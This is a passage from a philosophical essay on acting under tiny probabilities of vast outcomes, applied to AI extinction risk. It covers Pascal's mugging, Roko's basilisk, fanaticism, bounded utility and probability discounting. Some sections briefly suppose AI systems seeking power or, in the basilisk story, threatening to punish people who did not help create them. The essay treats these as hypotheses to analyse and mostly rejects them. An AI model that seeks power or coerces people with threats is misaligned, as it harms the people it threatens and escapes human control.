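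Ord notes that a 1 in 400 chance of lasting 500 million years, as long as the nautilus, would by itself give humanity an expected future of 1.25 million years, which is more than the million years Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. That average is correct, but in the other 399 cases out of 400, humanity might last only a few centuries. Ord suggests that the better criticism of such estimates is that most of the expected value comes from very unlikely outcomes, rather than that the expected value is wrong. The debate about fanaticism is over whether that is a good reason to ignore this value.

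### The people alive now

Some reductions in risk are worth paying for even if one ignores distant generations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their calculation with future benefits discounted by 1% or 5% a year, which makes people born centuries from now count for very little. On the survey's estimates of biological risk, saving a year of life costs between $770 and $52,000, which is reasonable by the standards of rich countries' health services. On their other two estimates, it costs between $110,000 and $16 million. They put the dividing line between reasonable and excessive cost at an extinction risk of about 0.01% per year. The case for acting on behalf of people now alive therefore depends on the probability of extinction in a way that Bostrom's calculation was supposed to avoid.

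Thorstad grants that some projects may be worthwhile for present people alone, and says his argument does little to challenge them. Ord accepts that if the risk stays high, the value of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'". A good health charity can save a life for about $5,000. At that price, the eight million lives in Gowers's example would justify spending about $40 billion, and Bostrom's 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction in risk, which saves 83 people, is worth about $400,000.

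## What if the opposite scenario is as likely?

Most of the calculations so far assume that an attempt to prevent extinction either works or does nothing. If the attempt could also cause extinction, the same vast stakes count against it. Diderot noticed a version of this problem in Pascal's wager, and it also affects arguments about AI.

### Rival gods

Diderot replied that an imam could reason just as Pascal did, which philosophers call the many-gods objection. On its own, this objection doesn't help an atheist. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam then both have infinite expected value, while unbelief has only finite expected value. So the atheist adds a god who saves only unbelievers. If that god has any probability above zero, unbelief has infinite expected value too,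 and the wager no longer favours any of the three.

Duncan thinks this is too easy. Imagine an urn with a million balls, of which one is white. One lottery ticket pays out if you draw a black ball, and the other pays out if you draw the white one. The first ticket is clearly better even if the prize is infinite happiness, although both have infinite expected value. Duncan therefore replaces infinity with a finite number *H*, which can be as large as you like. Christianity is then a better bet than unbelief if

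(*c* − *s*) × *H* > *f*,

where *c* is your credence in the god who saves only Christians, *s* is your credence in the god who saves only unbelievers, and *f* is whatever unbelief gains you in this life. Since *H* is enormous, *f* hardly matters, and the answer depends on whether *c* is larger than *s*.

The mere possibility of a rival god is therefore not enough to defeat the wager, and we have to compare the evidence for each god. Duncan regards the New Testament as weak evidence for the first. But a good god who left little evidence of his existence would be more likely to reward people who withheld belief for lack of evidence than people who believed anyway. Duncan concludes that nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely enough to say which is larger, so we can't use the wager to decide what to do.

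This result is weaker than showing that the two gods cancel out. For someone with credences of 0.00002 and 0.00001 in the two gods, the calculation would still overwhelmingly favor Christianity because of a difference they have little reason to trust.

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post on Pascal's mugging had a similar argument. One pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause endless suffering in some other world, but it might equally prevent suffering, so this is no reason to avoid typing it. Another replied that the mugger is different because he has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third answered that this may not apply to somebody who opens with an outrageous claim to get money. All three were right to ask whether anything makes the threatened outcome more likely than its opposite.

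### Why Mortimer Snodgrass?

In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky gives that name to the mistake of considering one possibility without its rivals. He imagines police in a town of a million people investigating a murder with no witnesses or fingerprints. A detective suggests that they consider whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane did it. He might have, but so might anyone else in town. Unless the detective has evidence against Mortimer in particular, the detective isn't justified in even asking the police to consider him.

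The amount of evidence needed is easy to underestimate. One can measure evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of suspects. Narrowing a million suspects to one takes about 20 bits, and about 17 of those are needed to get down to ten. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to produce a shortlist, a step the detective has skipped.

Later evidence can then mislead people. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy as a suspect, and of the three suspects, only Mortimer has brown hair. A witness reports that the killer had brown hair, and the police think they have solved the case. If half the town has brown hair, the probability that Mortimer did it has risen only from one in a million to one in 500,000.

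People can make this mistake about AI in either direction. Not knowing what advanced AI will do is no more a reason to expect extinction than to expect that everything will be fine. Carlsmith tries to supply the missing evidence with six premises, which give reasons to expect AI systems to seek power. Readers may find those reasons weak, but he didn't choose the scenario arbitrarily.

It is also much easier to search for scenarios that favor the opposite decision when the probability is substantial. At most 100 mutually exclusive scenarios can each have a probability of 1%, and one can examine them all. But as many as a sextillion (10<sup>21</sup>) can each have a probability of one in a sextillion, and nobody can check whether the ones left out favor the opposite decision. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how anyone who acts on a one-in-a-sextillion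 chance can rule out the possibility that human extinction would be good because happy and virtuous crabs would evolve in our place.

Promised benefits need the same comparison. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer imagines a beggar who offers to bring about utopia instead of threatening a catastrophe, and the same logic applies. Anyone who would delay AI because of a tiny chance of disaster should also consider the tiny chance that delay would forfeit an equally large benefit.

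### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, Roko, a user of the website LessWrong, described a future AI that is generally benevolent but punishes people who, before it existed, knew about existential risks and didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the argument is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put you in danger.

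Roko's reasoning relied on an unusual theory of cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two copies of the same program will make the same choice, so each can cooperate knowing that the other will too, even if they never communicate. Roko thought a person who could predict a future AI well enough would be in a similar position. The AI could then influence people in its past, because they would foresee its punishments and try to avoid them.

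The simplest reply is the many-gods objection. Let *p* be your credence in an AI that punishes people for not helping to create it, and *q* your credence in one that punishes people for helping, perhaps because its makers thought earlier developers had been reckless. If either punishment would cost you *L*, and helping costs you *c*, then helping is worth

(*p* − *q*) × *L* − *c*.

If *p* and *q* are equal, the threats cancel and only *c*, the downside of helping, is left. But as with the mugger's threat, even the slightest difference between *p* and *q* would outweigh *c* if *L* were large enough.

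Roko's theory offers a reason to think *p* is larger. An AI that punishes people who didn't help gives them a motive to build it, while one that punishes helpers discourages its own creation. But this matters only if the threat can work, and Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think it can't. Once the AI exists, punishing people would use resources and gain it nothing. It would do better if people believed the threat and it never carried it out. In 2014 he added that, as far as he knew, nobody on Earth understood such an AI well enough to be open to this kind of blackmail, even if they wanted to be. If he is right, the remaining possibilities are AIs that punish people for some unrelated reason, and we have no evidence about whom they would punish.

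Different versions of the story imply different conduct. The New Republic sums up the popular version as "invent AI or be cast into hell". The AI in that version might punish someone who gives everything to a campaign to slow down AI, while the AI in Roko's post might spare the same person.

Roko intended the argument as a reason not to build this kind of AI, and most LessWrong users rejected it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which led many outsiders to assume that people on the site believed the argument.

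### Safety measures that backfire

Cases are harder when there is real evidence that an action would help and some evidence that it would do harm. Commenters on the student's career calculation noted that safety research might make AI easier to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk. Some advocates share part of this concern. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has warned that safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable, and that researchers should take care not to add to the danger.

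Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, who quote his warning, offer a more general argument. A rock climber four feet off the ground asks you for chalk. You are certain that she will fall sooner or later. The chalk will help her climb higher, so instead of breaking a few bones she may die. You shouldn't give it to her. They argue that AI safety measures could be like the chalk, on three assumptions:

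- A serious failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

They don't object to precautions in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

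Suppose that without safety measures, an AI system is certain to fail early and kill 100,000 people. With them, it may never fail, but if it does, it kills all 8.3 billion people on Earth. The measures save lives in expectation only if they bring the probability of failure below 1 in 83,000.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimist's reply that failure is not certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that the last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, while doing damage requires no precision. Powerful AI could help with protection, but a disaster might happen if its capacity for harm were ahead even briefly. Another reply they consider is that people could prepare for failure by limiting the damage.

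A better reply is that the first failure may not stop AI development. A climber with a broken ankle goes home, but a company whose AI system causes a disaster may repair the fault and carry on. If so, going without safety measures leads to the small disaster and then the large one. The argument by Cappelen and colleagues is most persuasive if an early disaster would frighten people into stopping, and nobody knows whether it would.

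### A tenth of the benefit

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.9% chance of causing it. An advocate who counts only the chance of preventing it will claim 83 million expected lives saved. The net reduction in risk is 0.1 percentage points, so the true figure is 8.3 million.

| Chance of preventing extinction | Chance of causing it | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
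| 1% | 0% | 83 million |
| 1% | 0.5% | 41.5 million |
| 1% | 0.9% | 8.3 million |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1% | 1.1% | −8.3 million |

If the chance of harm is 1.1% rather than 0.9%, the project causes 8.3 million expected deaths instead of preventing as many. Few estimates in this field are nearly that precise. If the errors in the estimated chances of benefit and harm are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, there is a 36% chance that the project increases the risk.

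Larger stakes multiply the harm as well as the benefit. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> future lives therefore increases the size of the expected value without making it clearer whether that value is positive or negative.

If the estimates are unbiased, the project is still worth 8.3 million expected lives, and an expected-value maximiser should go ahead. But investigating first would be better. Someone who could learn the true figures and cancel the project if it was harmful would save about 14 million expected lives, provided the delay did no damage.

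Critics have to do this subtraction too. Pointing out that safety work *could* backfire is like pointing out that a god who rewards atheists could exist. Abandoning the work could also end in disaster, so critics need some evidence about which outcome is more likely.

### When ignorance cancels out

Almost any action has effects that nobody can foresee. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman centuries ago, not knowing that Hitler would be among her descendants. The philosopher James Lenman used such cases against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, he argued that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total, so a consequentialist could hardly say whether even Hitler acted wrongly.

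Greaves agrees in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the unforeseen effects are large. If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children are born. Those children's lives will matter far more than one safe crossing. The good and bad effects won't balance out either. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will be about 80 away from zero on average, and with a million effects it will be about 800 away.

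The *expected* values of these effects do cancel. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant who would not otherwise have been born, but so might ignoring her. If you have no more reason to believe one than the other, you should give them equal credence. Together they then add nothing to the case for or against helping, so you can decide on the foreseeable benefit alone.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. The principle can give contradictory answers, depending on how the possibilities are divided. If you know only that a book has a cover of a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves thinks the principle is safer than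 Lenman supposes. In the old lady's case, the two possibilities are mirror images, so there is no similar problem in dividing them.

Greaves calls such cases simple and contrasts them with complex cases, in which we have specific reasons to expect systematic effects in different directions, and the reasons on one side don't mirror those on the other. AI safety research looks like a complex case. It may reveal a dangerous fault before a system goes on sale, or it may reassure a company enough to sell a system that is still dangerous. These effects work through different mechanisms and need different evidence, so we can't assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

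The distinction is still useful as a test. If you could swap the good and bad effects without changing any of your evidence, you can ignore them. By this test, you can ignore the basilisk if Yudkowsky's objections are right. You can't ignore the effects of a treaty to slow AI, because there are specific reasons to think it would allow more time and others to think it would favour countries that cheat. Someone who ignores those effects because they are hard to predict is assuming that they add up to zero.

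### Kent's three demands

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) proposes that taking an unlikely, high-impact scenario seriously should require a lower bound on its probability *p*, an upper bound on its impact *I*, and a search for other hypotheses whose product *pI* is similar or higher.

The lower bound on probability prevents advocates from relying only on the fact that nobody has ruled the scenario out, and the upper bound on impact prevents them from claiming a larger impact whenever someone questions the probability. Searching for other hypotheses addresses rival gods and Mortimer Snodgrass. But the two bounds don't guarantee that *pI* is large. An event with a probability of at least 1% and an impact of at most 8.3 billion deaths might kill nobody, so an advocate also needs a lower bound on the impact.

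A claim that something is safe needs an upper bound on the probability instead. In 2000, Kent criticised physicists who were reassured by a bound of 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> on the chance that a collider experiment would destroy the Earth. That bound allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive.

Kent applies the demands to a proposal of his own. He thinks there may be physics beyond quantum theory that would make computers, and therefore AI, much more powerful. Humans may have only about 30 years to direct physics research before AI takes over, and he would prefer that they discover it while they can still influence how AI develops. He assigns 1% credence to each of two routes by which new physics might transform computing in the medium term.

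He admits he has no definitive answers to the questions his demands raise, but still calls for a larger research effort. He adds that credences a thousand times smaller would also justify it, unless worries about Pascal's mugging require a large discount. The lower bound therefore matters very little to his argument, since one in 100,000 would support it almost as well as 1%.

It is also uncertain whether the research would help or do harm. Kent asks whether a human discovery would make a friendlier form of AI significantly more likely. It might instead give companies far more powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them, bringing forward the danger the research was meant to reduce.

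## Is it rational to ignore very small probabilities?

Suppose an advocate has subtracted the possible harms and checked the rival scenarios, and a tiny chance of doing enormous good remains. Someone who maximises expected value must act on that chance if the good is large enough. Many people would rather ignore it, as they would ignore Bostrom's mugger, but it is hard to find a rule that allows this without absurd results in other cases.

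### Fifty thousand trades

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a probability ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. If value has no upper limit, anyone who maximises expected value is a fanatic, because any *V* above *v*/ε is large enough. The definition doesn't mention expected value, so people who reject expected value can also be fanatics.

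In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call almost the same view recklessness, and use a story to show how hard it is to avoid. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and keeps making offers like this. After *n* trades, you have a 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> chance of living 10<sup>*n*</sup> years.

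| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on offer | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | about 1 in 2 |
| 2,300 | 10<sup>2,300</sup> | about 1 in 10 |
| 13,800 | 10<sup>13,800</sup> | about 1 in a million |
| 46,000 | 10<sup>46,000</sup> | about 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. But if you accept all 50,000 trades, you give up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

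There are three ways to respond. You can be reckless and say that the last ticket is better than the first. You can be timid and refuse one of the trades. Or you can give up transitivity, the principle that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*. These are the only options because, if there is always another trade that improves your ticket, enough trades will take you to any probability above zero, however small, and transitivity makes the final ticket better than the first. The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers, and a similar one works for years of suffering.

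If you give up transitivity, you can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil can then exploit you, because after all 50,000 trades you would pay him to return the original ticket, and he could start again. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, although they accept that the problems with the other two options give some support to doing so.

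Timidity in the exact sense means that for some prize and some pair of probabilities, which can be as close together as you like, no increase in the prize makes up for moving from the higher probability to the lower. This is much stranger than caution, although being timid sounds like common sense. In everyday life, both timidity and recklessness are easy to recognise. Francis, in a *Summary* of the paper, says it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win tomorrow's lottery.

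Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to make this harder to accept. The golden ticket has a 10% chance of coming up, and if it does, a machine saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to replace the machine with one that saves 10,000 lives but fails 1% of the time, and saves 999 when it fails. That is surely an improvement. The next machine has the same failure rate and saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives, and the machine saves nobody when it fails. A timid person who thinks that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number has to reject one of these improvements.

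### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In an example called Dyson's Wager, you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One will buy bednets and certainly save one life. The other does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance that your donation, and only your donation, will lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that it seems wrong to let someone die for such a small chance, but concludes that you should fund the research.

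One of his arguments is about scale. Suppose you deny fanaticism and say that saving 1,000 lives for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. If you also say that the same chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one life for certain, your ranking changes when you multiply the numbers of lives by 1,000, although every life is worth the same and the probabilities haven't changed.

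If you say no however small the certain benefit is, you avoid that problem but face another. You must then accept that curing one headache for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives. So somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there are two almost identical probabilities where no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both answers more absurd than fanaticism.

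Wilkinson responds to the objection that fanaticism is too counterintuitive to be true by arguing that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good reasons to distrust a feeling that 1% is negligible, but weaker reasons to distrust the feeling that 10<sup>−100</sup> is negligible, since nobody has shown that people who ignore chances that small do worse as a result.

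Fanaticism also has problems, and the classic illustration is the St Petersburg gamble. It offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any finite prize. But every prize in the gamble is finite, so the gamble is better than each of its own possible results, and you would give up whatever you won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic faces gambles like this even without using expected value. Fanaticism guarantees that a large enough prize can always make up for a lower probability, so one can build the gamble by adding one prize after another.

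They also show that fanaticism leads back to Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of a sufficiently long life is better than 100 more years for certain, the same chance of an infinite life must be better too. So any chance of an infinite reward, however small, beats any finite reward. In their example, our distant descendants are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and must choose between building a utopia and researching how to produce infinite value. If the descendants are fanatics, they will choose the research and continue it until they are *completely* certain it can't succeed.

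We can hope that both goals call for much the same actions today, since a civilisation that survives and flourishes is also in the best position to find infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas point out that our reasons for those actions would still change. The main reason not to smoke, for example, would be that you might live until somebody discovered how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would matter much less.

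### A limit on how much anything can matter

Another response is to keep the usual mathematics but put an upper limit on utility, the number that the theory assigns to each outcome. As a prize grows, its utility gets closer to the limit without reaching it. Suppose the utility of *x* more years of happy life is

*x* / (*x* + 100),

so that 100 years are worth 0.5 and no number of years is worth more than 1. You would accept the devil's first five trades, which give you a 99.5% chance of living another 100,000 years. You would refuse the sixth. Increasing the prize to a million years raises its utility by less than 0.1%, which is too little to make up for the lower chance.

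Bounded utility is attractive because it lets an agent refuse the devil's and the mugger's offers without giving up transitivity or the standard axioms of expected utility theory. It also deals with the St Petersburg gamble, since no combination of prizes can have infinite expected utility. And each extra year of life plausibly means less to somebody who has already lived for 100,000 years.

It is less plausible that the billionth life saved matters less than the first. Many moral theories set no limit on the value of helping people, and Beckstead and Thomas find a limit especially hard to believe for bad outcomes, since additional suffering doesn't seem less bad when there is already a lot of it. A limit can also make the value of helping people depend on how much good there is elsewhere. If enough happy people lived in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be close to the limit,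 and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly improve it.

The limit on utility can also cause trouble when no probability is small. Suppose 10<sup>10</sup> more years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit. A coin toss gives you those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You can increase the prize for heads to 10<sup>80</sup> years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails. Almost everyone would accept the change, but with bounded utility you may have to refuse because the extra years add less utility than the extra second takes away.

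Bounding utility doesn't completely remove the influence of long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was always wonderful, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was wonderful, total utility is already near its upper bound and helping everyone now alive adds almost nothing, but if it was terrible, helping even a few people adds a lot. A citizen with bounded utility might therefore choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

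Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, identifies another problem with limiting utility. If an outcome's value is the sum of what it contains for each person, a limit can favour a choice that is better for no one and worse for some. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two people both get 10 units of welfare or both get nothing. The alternative is to give 9.9 units to one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and nothing to the other. The first option is better for both people, because each has a 50% chance of 10 units instead of 9.9. But its total is equally likely to be 20 or 0, while the second option's total is always 9.9. If a total of *x* has a utility of *x* / (*x* + 10), the first option has an expected utility of 0.33 and the second 0.50, so maximising expected utility favours the option that is worse for both.

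### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

The most direct response is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of it.

Smith argues that real people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any decision rule has to allow a margin of error. Everybody accepts that you may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. With a margin of error, you may also ignore outcomes whose probability is very slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error too. If you may ignore anything below ε, you may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith's preferred version is also less help against a mugger than it may seem, because the threshold can vary between choices.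 In a choice with finitely many outcomes, it can always be lower than the probability of the least likely outcome.

Monton argues that you only live once, so the common defense of expected value, that it gives the best results in the long run, doesn't work for very long shots. Nobody lives long enough to expect one to succeed. Someone who took a one-in-a-billion gamble every day for sixty years would have only about a 1 in 46,000 chance of ever winning. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when only your own life is at stake. But he says that what matters in moral decisions is how the world goes, and that enough people are making choices for even fanatical gambles to succeed eventually.

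This reply works better for some gambles than for others. If everyone now alive took a separate gamble with a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of success every day for sixty years, the chance of even one success would be about 1 in 550,000. Efforts to prevent extinction all concern the same event, so they aren't separate gambles, and a success elsewhere can't make up for a failure.

The simplest version of discounting also has a technical flaw, because its result depends on how you divide up the outcomes. Suppose you divide a 10% risk of extinction into a million equally likely scenarios, one for each combination of cause and date. Each has a probability of one in ten million, so ignoring any scenario less likely than one in a million would remove the entire risk. If the outcomes are continuous, as when a random process gives you somewhere between zero and one year of life, each exact value has a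 probability of zero, so you would ignore every possible outcome.

Beckstead and Thomas repair this by grouping outcomes according to how good they are. In their method, which they call tail discounting, you rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, set aside a small share of the probability at each end, and calculate the expected value of the rest. You use the ends only to break ties. This solves the problem of division because all the ways humanity could die out are at the bad end of the ranking, and their combined probability is still 10%.

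But even the repaired version needs a threshold, and there is no good place to put one. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the rule ignores chances just below that, yet a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain good. Near the threshold, the size of the prize stops mattering, so creating one happy life with a probability slightly above it is at least as good as creating 10<sup>80</sup> with a probability slightly below it. A threshold of one in a million would also mean that the average American voter should have ignored their 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 election. Beckstead and Thomas note that the threshold could be vague, which would make the jump less arbitrary but wouldn't remove it.

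*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who discount small probabilities can be led into a sure loss of money. This is because they violate Independence, the axiom that your preference between two options shouldn't change when you add the same chance of something else to both.

Suppose you ignore any chance below one in a million. You have a ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives, and you prefer it to saving one life for certain. You then learn that the ticket will be valid only if a coin lands heads. Its chance is now 0.75 in a million, which you ignore, so you pay a small fee to exchange it for a ticket that saves one life if the coin lands heads. If it lands heads, the first ticket's chance returns to 1.5 in a million, and you pay a second fee to get back the ticket you started with. If it lands tails, neither ticket saves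 anyone, and you have still paid the first fee. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid such losses and concludes that this kind of exploitation undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. The same problem also affects other theories that violate Independence.

### Vast numbers in few words

Some people hope that the right prior will make the problem go away, because a promise of 10<sup>50,000</sup> happy years should start with an extremely low probability. But a prior that favours simple hypotheses doesn't do this, as Yudkowsky's mugger showed. If a hypothesis takes *k* bits to write down, its prior is roughly

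2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

Changing "10 to the power 50,000" to "10 to the power 500,000" adds one digit, or about 3.3 bits, so the prior falls by a factor of ten, while the prize grows by a factor of 10<sup>450,000</sup>.

Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but that doesn't guarantee that they fall fast enough to offset the growing number of victims. If every possible number of victims *N* had a probability of at least 1/*N*, the total would be infinite, so *most* large numbers must have very low probabilities. But there can be exceptions, since a prior can give a probability of one in 10,000 to exactly 10<sup>100</sup> victims if it gives less to other numbers. Under a simplicity prior, the exceptions are the numbers with short descriptions, which are the ones a mugger will mention.

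Such a prior makes the problem worse if utility is unlimited. For any act, one can describe simple scenarios in which it leads to larger and larger rewards. The rewards grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the expected value grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Scenarios in which the act leads to larger and larger disasters have the opposite effect, so the overall expected value may be undefined.

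### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested what is called a leverage penalty, which lowers the prior in proportion to the number of people whose fate you supposedly control. If 3^^^^3 people exist and one of them can decide what happens to all of them, the probability that you are that person should be about 1 in 3^^^^3 before you look at the evidence. Multiplying this probability by the number of lives at stake gives an expected value of about one life, however large a number the mugger chooses.

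The penalty is better justified than a threshold, because most people aren't in a position to decide the fate of everyone else. But it causes a problem when somebody appears to be in that position. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger, having failed to persuade his victim, tears a hole in the sky, and the victim replies that the claim is still too improbable to believe. Yudkowsky calls this character Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books. Overcoming a prior of 1 in 3^^^^3 would take far more bits of evidence than anyone's senses can supply in a lifetime, so the Muggle can't come to believe the mugger even if the mugger is telling the truth.

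Seeing a hole in the sky would not be strong enough evidence of the mugger's powers, even if a real hole were just as improbable as those powers. You might see one because you were hallucinating, and the chance of that is much higher than 1 in 3^^^^3.

The objection is much less serious for the stakes people usually discuss in connection with AI. Overcoming a penalty for all 8.3 billion people alive takes about 33 bits of evidence. A president can easily have that much, since ordinary facts such as a name and an address are enough to identify one person among billions. Even Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> future lives require only about 173 bits. So people can still believe that they could affect human extinction under the penalty, but they need evidence about their own position as well as about the danger. Thornley's criticism of high P(doom) requires the same.

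The penalty also doesn't apply to bystanders who overhear the mugger, because they have no special power over anyone's fate. They may therefore find his story far more credible than his victim does, although both heard the same words. Because the penalty depends on the number of people affected, it doesn't cover a threat to torture one person for 3^^^3 years unless one extends it to moments of experience. More generally, people may choose a prior because it leads to decisions they are comfortable with, when its purpose is to describe what the world is probably like.

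### Dominance and an uncertain universe

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) starts from a much weaker rule than maximising expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Each has a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational. Tarsney proposes that every other choice is permissible.

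On its own, the rule permits far too much. It doesn't even require you to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second option gives a slightly higher chance of saving at least ten. Tarsney found that the rule becomes much stricter if you care about the total value in the world and are very uncertain how much there is already.

Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. Take any level of total value, *x*. The gamble raises the total to *x* or more if the value of the rest of the world is below *x* by no more than two lives and you win. It drops the total below *x* if the value of the rest of the world is at or above *x* by less than one life and you lose. If your uncertainty about the rest of the world is spread widely enough, the first case is about twice as likely as the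 second, because it covers a range twice as wide. The gamble therefore gives a better chance of reaching *x*, and since this is true for every *x*, it dominates doing nothing.

For ordinary gambles, the rule gives almost the same result as maximising expected value. In Tarsney's example, you are 95% sure of the background total to within 500 lives either way, and a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a chance *p* of saving two lives. The gamble has positive expected value if *p* is above 25% and is dominant if *p* is above about 25.2%. If it might instead save 2,000 lives, expected value favours it when *p* is above 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.3%, twelve times as much. The rule therefore leaves you more freedom to refuse a gamble when the case for it depends on a small chance of a large benefit.

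When the choice is between saving one life and a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number, the threshold above which rationality requires taking the gamble is roughly 1 divided by the width, in lives, of the range that contains the middle half of your uncertainty. Tarsney thinks this range should cover the value of at least a billion lives, which puts the threshold at about 10<sup>−9</sup> or lower. At a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>, either choice is plausibly permissible. It makes little difference whether the prize is 10<sup>52</sup> lives or an infinite number.

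This explains better than a fixed cut-off why long shots become optional, but the threshold depends on how uncertain you are about the universe. Tarsney says a billion lives is a conservative figure. The observable universe contains at least 200 billion galaxies, and nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the whole universe. If your uncertainty ranges over 10<sup>25</sup> lives, you have to accept gambles with a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, so the rule may be almost as demanding as fanaticism. Tarsney would accept this because he thinks the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about long shots.

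Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to *defend* fanaticism. Suppose you think a gamble is no better than saving one life. If you are uncertain enough about how much value there was in ancient Egypt, the gamble may still dominate, and you must then judge it better, even though nothing you do can change ancient Egypt. He then replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less, and supposes that years of research could tell you exactly how much value it contained. You must prefer the gamble now, even though you already know that, whatever you learned, you would go back to thinking it was no better.

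This is a serious problem for someone who insists that long shots are never better than modest certain goods. It is milder for Tarsney, whose rule permits either option, without ranking them, once the uncertainty is gone. A person can therefore take the gamble both before and after the research without breaking the rule. It is still odd that archaeological research could end someone's obligation to give money to a long shot.

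### Doubt about the rule itself

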